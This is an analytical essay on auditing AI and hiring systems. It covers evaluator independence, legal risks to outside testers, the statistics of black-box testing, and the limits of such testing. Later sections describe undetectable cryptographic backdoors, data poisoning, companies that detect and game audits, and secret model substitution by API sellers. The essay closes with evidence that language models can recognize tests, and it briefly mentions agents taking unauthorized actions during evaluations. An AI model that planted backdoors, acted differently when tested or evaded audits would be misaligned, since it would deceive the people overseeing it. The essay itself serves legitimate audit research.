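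In an early description, the trade body techUK (2024) reported that the AI Security Institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It would publish selected results but withhold proprietary and security-sensitive material, and it did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives its purposes as informing governments about risks and helping leading developers strengthen their systems. The second purpose gives developers a reason to cooperate, but it also makes the institute partly their adviser. Even so, in the summer of 2026 the institute reported unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own tests.

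The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), housed in the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has wide access to AI models but publishes little. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which a private evaluator would struggle to arrange. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and the government's understanding of AI capabilities and international competition, none of which requires CAISI to tell the public anything.

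By November 2026 the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the White House's own voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The White House completed the framework in August but did not release it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then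 declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Stein and colleagues propose giving public bodies a part in the most sensitive tests. But those bodies have political superiors, and a government that wants its own companies to win an international race may not want to publicize those companies' failures.

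### When the client influences the question

An auditor that is free to publish everything it finds can still mislead readers if the audit's question was too narrow. Critics raised this problem with both commissioned audits of hiring software that Bogen compares, those of HireVue and pymetrics.

ORCAA audited one use of HireVue's product, the ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that this claimed far more than the audit supported. The audit had not tested HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces, a controversial feature that the company was dropping at about the time of the announcement.

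Pymetrics paid about $104,000 to Northeastern University, its academic auditors' institution. The auditors found that the company's software met the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a group's selection rate suggests discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. They did not test whether the games applicants played predicted job performance. Given enough applicants, a tool that chose them by coin toss would also meet the rule. The auditors were open about the audit's scope, so this criticism concerns what the audit can support rather than their honesty.

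The research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI reasoning, in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only after this announcement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI held back. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for openness. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was funding the work.

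OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no good evidence that it broke its word. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but this doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, because Epoch tested a different version of the model from the one in OpenAI's reported result, probably with less computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. The secrecy was still harmful, because readers judged a striking result without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. Disclosure would have made a real difference here, although it could do little in Gujarat.

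### Testing without permission

Gao and colleagues sent fictitious job applications to language models without needing an invitation, and their requests looked like ordinary business use. Testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack is riskier because the tester has to try to get harmful output from it.

Anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, which typically forbid getting around safeguards, reverse engineering and producing harmful content. Much safety testing involves doing these things. If a tester breaks the terms, the developer can close the account without going to court. The image generator Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist, while he was showing that it would reproduce scenes from copyrighted films. A ban punishes the tester and also prevents anyone from using that account to check whether the company has fixed the problem.

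Computer-misuse law is the more frightening threat, though courts have narrowed it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and it also lets victims sue. Researchers long worried that breaking a website's terms might count as unauthorized access. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination using fictitious profiles, a federal judge held that violating the sites' terms would not be a crime under the act. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly in another case a year later, and since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But private companies can still sue, and the department's policy concerns security flaws, so a study of racial bias or dangerous medical advice may not qualify.

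Outside testers also face a risk under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research into bias and other harms in AI systems. The Copyright Office had concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms of service and account bans, which an exemption could not remove.

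*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers make two promises to outside testers. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow set rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would protect those people from account suspensions. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, the proposal would let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, or give suspended users a transparent appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

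Progress since then has been partial. OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programs, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that other companies can adopt. Security researchers in Britain have long wanted a defence under the Computer Misuse Act of 1990, and in December 2025 the security minister said the government was working on one.

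The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most concrete wording. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing or for publishing the results, if the evaluators follow certain rules. A developer may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, which leaves evaluators much freer than if they needed its approval to publish. However, the promise is part of a scheme in which developers choose evaluators from applicants, so anyone who tests without applying can't rely on it.

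### Knowledge and credibility

Developers have a serious case for relying on their own staff and invited experts. The Frontier Model Forum argues that internal teams know their systems deeply, and that outsiders should complement their work without replacing it. Reviews of a test's design are most useful while the developer can still improve the test, but uninvited testers can only start after the model is released. Some risks also arise before release, when a company uses the model internally.

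Invited reviewers can learn of problems that nobody with an ordinary account could discover. For example, OpenAI found incidents of misbehavior while monitoring its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol and shared them with METR. Invited reviewers can also get problems fixed quickly and quietly. In 2025 METR recommended changes to OpenAI's safety experiments on its gpt-oss models, and OpenAI followed up on the recommendations before METR published an account of them. Some delay in publishing is in everyone's interest, because disclosing a security flaw before the company has repaired it could help attackers.

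These are good reasons to expect insiders and invited experts to find more, but they don't give an outsider reason to believe a reassuring report. An evaluator with deeper access bases more of its conclusions on facts that readers cannot check. The Forum's guidance has developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which lets the developer decide what is meaningful. A diligent company and a careless one could both follow that guidance and announce that experts had reviewed their models, and the public could not tell them apart.

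Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for an assessor turning private evidence into public conclusions, though he doesn't mean to imply anything improper. Sometimes this is the only option because the evidence is sensitive. But readers then have to rely on the assessor's character and contract, and they should at least be able to read the contract. Buck adds that Redwood would survive losing its official relationships with developers, which gives it more freedom than an evaluator whose whole program depends on them.

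Outside assessors who work only from public evidence also face a problem when a company discloses little. They can either guess how safe the company is, which rewards secrecy, or give it a bad score for the silence. AI Lab Watch, a project that graded developers, initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed so little. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible, because they knew things about their company's security that the assessor did not. The public had no way to tell whether these employees were right.

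## What input-output testing can establish

Anyone who can open an account with an AI service can send it inputs and count the outputs, which is enough to answer some questions. By counting carefully, an auditor can show that a hiring tool rejects one group more often than another, or set an upper limit on how often a chatbot makes a particular mistake. How widely the findings apply depends on which inputs the auditor can get, and how many.

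### From a claim to a number

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, and an auditor with black-box access wants to know whether the chatbot ever recommends more than the maximum dose of a medicine. The audit has six steps.

1. Choose the claim. No test can settle whether the chatbot is "safe", but a count can support or refute the claim that it recommends an overdose in fewer than one in a thousand answers to dosing questions.
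2. Choose the inputs. Ideally the auditor draws them at random from the questions customers really ask. An auditor who can't get those has to write questions and hope they are similar.
3. Query the system, and record the version, the settings and the date. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so a single try can miss a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test that collected 9,000 answers per model from only 90 prompts.
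4. Score the answers by a rule fixed in advance. The same paper calculates failure rates under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts gibberish and any answer that isn't a refusal.
5. Estimate the failure rate, by dividing the failures by the number of tests.
6. State the uncertainty, as a range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the result.

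The effect of scoring errors is easy to underestimate. If the scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a thousand of them will produce about ten false alarms. If it misses half of the overdoses, the true overdose rate is about twice the measured rate.

### Selection rates and the impact ratio

In a discrimination audit, the estimate compares two groups. If a screening tool selects 45% of men and 30% of women for interview, the impact ratio is 30 / 45, or 0.67. That is below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, the usual test for adverse impact in the employee selection guidelines of the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination.

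Whether 0.67 means much depends on how many people applied. For selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants, a standard approximation gets the ends of the 95% confidence interval by multiplying and dividing the ratio by

exp(1.96 × √[(1 − *p*₁)/(*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*n*₂*p*₂)])

| Applicants in each group | Women and men selected | 95% interval for the ratio | What the auditor can conclude |
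|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 and 18 | 0.37 to 1.20 | The tool may select both groups at the same rate |
| 100 | 30 and 45 | 0.46 to 0.96 | The rates differ, but the true ratio may be above 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 300 and 450 | 0.59 to 0.75 | The true ratio is very probably below 0.8 |

Each group needs about 410 applicants for the entire interval to fall below 0.8. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the gap is significant both statistically and practically.

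The ratio can also mislead when the selection rates are very high or very low. A tool that selects 99% of men and 96% of women has a ratio of 0.97 and passes easily, yet it rejects women four times as often as men. A tool that selects 3% of men and 2% of women has a ratio of 0.67, the same as in the example above, though the rates differ by only one percentage point. Auditors should therefore publish the rates as well as the ratio.

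The four-fifths rule has lost most of its official backing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* adds that the vote was 2–1 and that employers remain liable under the statute for practices with a discriminatory effect. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the change would not stop other agencies from applying the guidelines. The impact ratio is only arithmetic, and New York City's hiring-audit law still uses it.

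### Changing one attribute at a time

Different selection rates for men and women don't show that the tool responds to sex, because the women who applied may have had less experience, for example. In a paired test like that of Gao and colleagues, only one attribute differs within each pair, so only that attribute can explain a consistent gap.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the counts of split pairs give a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points either side of the 2.12-point gap. Comparing 24,024 white-named candidates with 24,024 unrelated Black-named ones would have given a margin of roughly 0.9 points if the model had selected about half of all the candidates, because differences between the candidates would have added noise.

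A paired test covers only the attribute that the auditor changes. A tool might ignore names but still mark down applicants who took a career break or went to a women's college. Swapping "James" for "Emily" doesn't change those details, so the test would find no difference even though the tool selects fewer women. Selection rates from real applicants would show the gap. A name can also suggest both race and social class, and then the test can't show which one affected the result.

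Auditors should, where possible, both compare selection rates among real applicants and test whether changing only the name on an application changes the result. If selection rates differ between groups but changing the name has no effect, this suggests that the gap comes from some other feature of the applications or from a real difference between the groups of applicants.

### What a thousand clean tests show

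Suppose the pharmacy auditor sends 1,000 dosing questions and finds no overdoses. The measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the chatbot fails with probability *p* on each question, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

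The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%. At that failure rate, the expected number of overdoses in ten million uses would be 30,000. To lower the bound to ten overdoses in ten million uses, the auditor would need three million clean tests.

Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written mainly for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, and this matters a good deal for AI. If only 50 of the 1,000 dosing questions were in Spanish, the bound for Spanish speakers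 is about 6%.

The 30,000 is an upper bound, not the expected number of overdoses. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, warns that using the upper bound in further calculations out of caution may backfire. It favors combining the test result with other knowledge about the risk. If the auditor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, a thousand clean tests give an expected rate of about 0.1%, or 10,000 overdoses. The Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" starting assumption, gives about 5,000. Suppose the pharmacy's telephone line, run by people, gives a wrong dose 0.2% of the time. The chatbot looks worse than the telephone line if judged by its upper bound, but better if judged by either expected rate.

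How much an auditor can learn from a clean run also depends on how rare the failure in question is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that has a worrying failure rate with one that fails half as often, and calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds toward the safer model. Her example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean run multiplies the odds by about 14. At 0.1% the factor is 1.3, and at 0.001% the odds barely change. Even 100,000 clean tests would not double the odds if the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000.

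Kaur concludes from this that safety benchmarks are informative about common failures but provide almost no information about rare ones, which seems right, and that a larger benchmark is the wrong thing to ask for when failures are rare. A more skilled attack can do better. If a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the team would break the safe model 85% of the time, the factor is only 1.5. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. Measuring a real team's rates would require having it attack models already known to be safe or unsafe, and such models are hard to find for the most serious risks.

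### Whether the tests resemble real use

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the tests are independent and come from the same mix of inputs that the system meets in real use, and an auditor can't safely assume either. An auditor who makes 1,000 questions by rewording 20 originals may, in the worst case, have only 20 independent tests, which raises the bound from 0.3% to about 14%. Real customers misspell the names of medicines, ask about a child's weight in pounds, and bring up the dose at the end of a long conversation about something else. If the chatbot fails on those questions and the auditor didn't ask them, adding more tidy questions will narrow the interval, but the estimate will still leave out those failures.

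Auditors sometimes make their tests harder than ordinary use. A clean result is then more reassuring, but auditors cannot use the failure rate to estimate how often the model will fail in ordinary use. If 5% of expert attempts to break a model succeed, it does not follow that 5% of customers will see a harmful answer.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) separates the problem of unrepresentative tests from the problem of scale, and partly addresses the second. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused. Many queries had a small but real chance of producing one. The team then used the pattern among the ten riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk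 at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

This improves on counting failures, because a test with no failures can still reveal a risk of failures in later use. The method has two limits for an outside auditor. First, because estimating tiny probabilities by repeated sampling takes a great many queries, the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model in most of the experiments, which requires grey-box access. Second, Jones and colleagues assume that the small test and the later use draw on the same kinds of queries, so the forecast doesn't extend to attacks nobody has thought of yet.

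### Casper and O'Neil on the limits of black-box audits

Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA did the HireVue audit, rejects all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

| Limit, according to Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter | Auditors can use historical data on how the system treated real people |
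| Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately | True, but an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where |
| Results can mislead, since a system may pass a statistical test and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations inferred from inputs and outputs are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so test for harm instead |
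| The results give little help in fixing failures | Repair is an engineer's job, and an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest |

This disagreement is mostly about what an audit is for. O'Neil wants it to decide whether a system harms people, and leaves the causes to whoever has to fix them. She is largely right about tools that make one narrow decision repeatedly. In the hiring example, 1,000 applicants in each group were enough to show a serious gap without anyone looking inside the tool. The EEOC guidelines followed a similar order. If a hiring process as a whole showed no adverse impact, the enforcement agencies would usually not ask the employer to examine its parts. If it did show one, the employer was supposed to evaluate each part. O'Neil also makes a good point about conflicts of interest, since an auditor who sells repairs has a reason to find problems.

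Her reply on biased reasoning is weaker, because a system can pass "consistently" only under the conditions the auditor has data for. Suppose a screening tool has learned to prefer applicants who played a certain sport. This preference did not affect the selection rates of men and women among last year's applicants for sales jobs, but it might if the employer starts using the tool to hire engineers. Repeating the tests regularly would catch the change, though only after the tool had rejected some applicants. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

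The reply about historical data mostly fails for general-purpose models. An unreleased model has no record of its effects on the public, and after release people use it in ways that no earlier record covers. An audit based on outcomes also finds a harm only after it has happened. That may be acceptable for a hiring tool, where the employer can correct the tool and reconsider the applicants, but it isn't for some of the worst possible harms, such as help with a biological weapon.

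Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The 3/*n* bound, for example, depends on the assumption that tests resemble real use. Good historical records largely justify that assumption for a hiring tool, which is why O'Neil's method works there. No such records exist for a new model's rare failures, so the auditor must guess which inputs matter.

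Paired tests have the same limitation. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor can send the same questions twice, once from a self-described conservative and once from a liberal, and compare the answers. Matching answers are evidence only about those questions, and a general model will be asked many others.

Input-output testing may not show which part of a system produced a response. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because of its training or because a separate filter blocks the answer, and the two can look the same from outside. If the developer also sells the model to business customers without the filter, a test that finds no problems in the public chatbot is weak evidence of how the model will behave for those customers.

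O'Neil's audits also need more than the ability to send queries. She uses all the historical data she can get, which companies hand over voluntarily or because a regulator insists. Casper and colleagues would class such data as outside-the-box access. The two sides are therefore closer than the title of her post suggests, since she needs the company's records even though she doesn't need the weights or the code. A journalist with an ordinary account could run a paired test on a hiring tool, but not the kind of audit O'Neil defends.

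The records come from the auditee, so the auditor also has to check that they are complete, perhaps by submitting test applications and seeing whether they appear in the records. The 1978 guidelines called for employers to keep data on selection by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer had not kept this data and employed too few people from some group, the agencies that issued them could infer adverse impact from the missing data.

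## Where input-output testing fails

An auditor who relies on queries assumes that failures are common enough to turn up, that the company treats the auditor's queries like anyone else's, that the tested model is the one people use, and that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in normal use. Any of these assumptions can be false even when every answer looks normal.

### Rare triggers

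If a system fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent random queries hit at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Failure rate | 1,000 queries | 100,000 queries | 3,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 10% | 95% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

The 95% in the third row is the 3/*n* bound worked in reverse. Even a large audit of 100,000 queries will miss a one-in-a-million failure nine times out of ten. Ten million real uses would produce about ten such failures, so a company's logs and complaints may well contain what the audit missed, though somebody still has to recognize it.

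Some rare triggers are deliberate. Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes the model's behavior. If the trigger is a string of eight random lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities. Even an auditor who knew the format and tried a billion strings would have roughly a 0.5% chance of finding it.

A cleverer backdoor can defeat any practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a way to get any application approved by altering a few trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants.

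The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether the trivial details of an application form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it runs the original model. Even a tester who can query both models side by side would have to forge a signature to find an input on which they differ, and no known method can do that with a realistic amount of computing. The construction works for any model, and a tester who sees some doctored applications still can't make a new one.

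That guarantee covers only people who send queries. An auditor with the weights might notice the extra machinery that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for certain simple models. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. No efficient procedure can then tell the tampered model from a clean one, even with the finished weights and all the training data, provided that some standard cryptographic problems are as hard as most experts believe.

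The stronger proof covers two training methods, both far simpler than those used for today's language models. Whether it extends to others is an open question, so it doesn't show that a frontier model could hide such a backdoor. The proof still means that an auditor who inspects a model's weights and finds nothing cannot, in general, rule out a backdoor. To do that, the auditor would have to check the training itself, and might have to supply the random numbers used in it.

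Defenders have a better chance against backdoors that enter through the training data, for instance when an outsider slips in mislabeled examples. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this kind of attack teaches the model to recognize a trigger from labeled examples, so a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the trigger. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible to recover.

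This argument is of limited use to an auditor. The defender needs examples of the trigger at work, which usually come from an incident or a lucky attack, so an auditor has none if the model has never misbehaved. The argument also leaves out backdoors written directly into the weights or planted through the randomness of training, and a developer could use either to deceive its auditor.

An auditor who can only query a model can aim tests at likely triggers instead of sampling at random. The auditor can also add small random changes to inputs, which may break a trigger that depends on exact details. Goldwasser and colleagues find that this second defense depends on knowing roughly how much the trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works.

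### Special treatment for the auditor

Volkswagen built cars with software that detected emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which made the case public in September 2015, the software monitored factors such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the official test, the car ran its full pollution controls. On the road it emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory readings were accurate but did not reflect emissions in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring instruments on board.

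An online service can recognise a test and change its behaviour more easily than a car can, because the company sees every query and often knows who sent it. Regulators also commonly have to give notice of an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) recounts a Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam ads it found. This removed real scams, but it made the regulators' results a poor guide to the ads they hadn't searched for.

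Hiding discrimination in a formal audit can take very little. Suppose the rule is that selection rates for two groups may differ by at most some tolerance. To pass, a company must change at least

(true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

answers. In an audit of 400 queries, split evenly, a company that is one percentage point over the limit needs to change two answers. An audit with few members of one group is easier still to fake.

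#### Asking for reasons

An auditor who asks a system to explain its decisions may get a false explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to asking a nightclub bouncer why he turned someone away. A bouncer who rejects people for their skin color can say it was their shoes. Similarly, a company can make a discriminatory decision, build a second model that reaches the same decision for that person without discriminating, and then explain the second model instead. The explanation fits both the facts about the person and the outcome, so the person can't detect the lie by checking it against them.

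Since an innocent model of this kind always exists for a single case, no single explanation can prove that a decision was fair. But false explanations given to many people can contradict each other. If the system rejects one applicant "because income is below $40,000" and approves another who earns $35,000, at least one explanation is false. Le Merrer and Trédan tested this on a German credit dataset and found that an observer comparing several explanations still had a low chance of catching a contradiction. For detecting discrimination by a bouncer, the older method of sending in people who differ only in skin color works better, as long as the bouncer doesn't recognize the testers.

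#### Choosing better questions

A company can also behave honestly throughout an audit and change its model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider a company that can switch to any model that gives the same answers to the questions already asked. They prove that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions, even one that adapts each question to the previous answers, protects the auditor better than picking them at random.

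If a model is infinitely flexible, its answer to one question puts no limit on its answer to any other. If an auditor has asked 1,000 of a million possible questions, the company can keep those 1,000 answers and change the remaining 999,000. Real models aren't infinitely flexible, but in experiments on common models for tabular data, the more flexible ones were harder to audit in this sense. The auditor's best response is to come back later, unannounced, with new questions, since repeating the old ones would reveal nothing.

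#### Using what the auditor already knows

A company that changes its model's answers to look fair usually makes some of them wrong. An auditor who has cases with known correct answers can therefore look for a suspicious number of errors. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that this check fails completely if the company knows which cases and answers the auditor has. The company can then pick responses that look both fair and accurate, so a public benchmark is a poor choice for the check.

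Private cases help, but less than one would hope. In simulations using photographs of celebrities and US census records, a dishonest company could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Larger audits, of up to 5,000 cases, solved the problem in only one of the four set-ups, where the task was to tell whether a person in a photograph was smiling. On harder tasks even honest models make many mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate a fairly high error rate, and a dishonest company can hide its lies among the ordinary errors. However, the simulations represent the worst case for the auditor, since the company receives all the audit questions at once and knows they are audit questions.

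The 2026 protocol from Godinot and colleagues removes that last advantage. The company first labels a large pool of cases and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves a random sample of them using a cryptographic technique that keeps the company from learning which ones. To be confident of passing, the company now has to falsify answers across the whole pool. The auditor also includes a few "canaries", cases whose true answers it knows independently, perhaps because it sent them earlier through the public service. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* canaries has a probability *q* of going unrecognized, the chance of catching at least one change is

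1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

In the ordinary audit above, with two changes in 400 answers and *q* at 0.8, five canaries would catch the company 2% of the time and fifty would catch it 18%. Calculations for three real datasets suggest that hiding the sample often roughly doubles the chance of detection. Where one group made up only 8% of the pool, detection remained unlikely even with fifty canaries. These figures also assume that the company changes enough answers to be fairly sure of passing. A company willing to risk failing could change fewer and be harder to catch.

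#### Covert queries

An auditor can check for altered answers by sending the audit questions again through ordinary accounts, which requires no cryptography or cooperation from the company. If two of 400 answers were altered, and the decision system always gives the same answer to the same input, re-asking all 400 questions would expose both, and re-asking 100 at random would expose at least one of them 44% of the time.

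Covert testing requires a publicly available service. Auditors can't open ordinary accounts on an unreleased model or on a screening tool that only employers can use. Spreading queries across accounts makes them harder to recognize, but a request for help with a nerve agent will stand out from any account. Records of real use can fill some of these gaps, but if the company supplies them, the auditor is trusting the company again. Conversations donated by users are better evidence, though donors may not be typical users.

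### Whether the tested model is the one people use

Audit results can go out of date even when no one is trying to deceive the auditor. Godinot and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice while Meta and independent scientists were studying whether it made users more politically polarized in 2020. Companies also update language models, along with the filters and standing instructions around them, and may keep the same product name. Sometimes several versions exist from the start. The public version of OpenAI's o3 that Epoch AI tested was not the one behind OpenAI's announced result.

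A related problem arises when one company sells access to a model that another company built. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a seller who advertises one model and secretly serves another, which might be a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family or a version with extra fine-tuning. A smaller model costs less to run, so the seller has a financial motive to substitute it. Auditors who tested the advertised model would then learn little about the service.

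The auditor needs to determine whether the seller's answers come from the probability distribution that the advertised model would produce. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run a genuine copy for comparison. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks the seller's answer to a prompt by score among a set of answers from the genuine copy. If both come from the same model, the seller's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should spread out evenly. The test uses ordinary-looking prompts because a dishonest seller could spot specially constructed ones and send only those to the real model.

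Substitution is harder to catch when the seller swaps only some of the answers, because no single answer reveals it. Honest sellers also use different randomness settings or add their own instructions, and a naive test would wrongly flag them all for substitution. These choices shift a whole batch of answers together, so *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusts for the common shift and then examines the most extreme differences that remain. On 26 honest services running two open models, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a seller replaced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

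That is good performance for a test that uses only text, but a single alarm doesn't justify an accusation. Suppose an auditor checks 100 sellers, five of whom cheat. With a 69% detection rate, the test would catch three or four of them, and at the highest false-alarm rate it would also flag six or seven honest sellers. Repeating the test will clear honest sellers who were flagged by chance, but not those whose unusual but legitimate settings trigger a false alarm every time.

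Most frontier models have secret weights, so an outside auditor has no genuine copy to compare. What the auditor can do is keep a record. During the audit, send a fixed set of prompts many times each and save the answers, then send the same prompts later through an ordinary account. If the audited model said "yes" to a certain prompt 50 times out of 100 and the public one says it 70 times, chance alone would produce a difference that large about four times in a thousand. (An auditor who compares hundreds of prompts has to set a stricter standard.)

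Input-output testing can show that a system has changed but not what changed. It could be a new model, a new filter or a sentence added to the instructions. The testing will also miss a change that affects only rare inputs, for the reasons in the table above. Cryptographic proof could establish which model produced an answer, but only with the developer's cooperation.

### Models that recognize tests

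In the cases so far, the company treats the auditor differently. A language model may also respond differently to an auditor without any instruction from the company, because test questions are often recognizable as tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It asked twelve models to classify 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score (AUROC) is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones, and all three have released newer models since.

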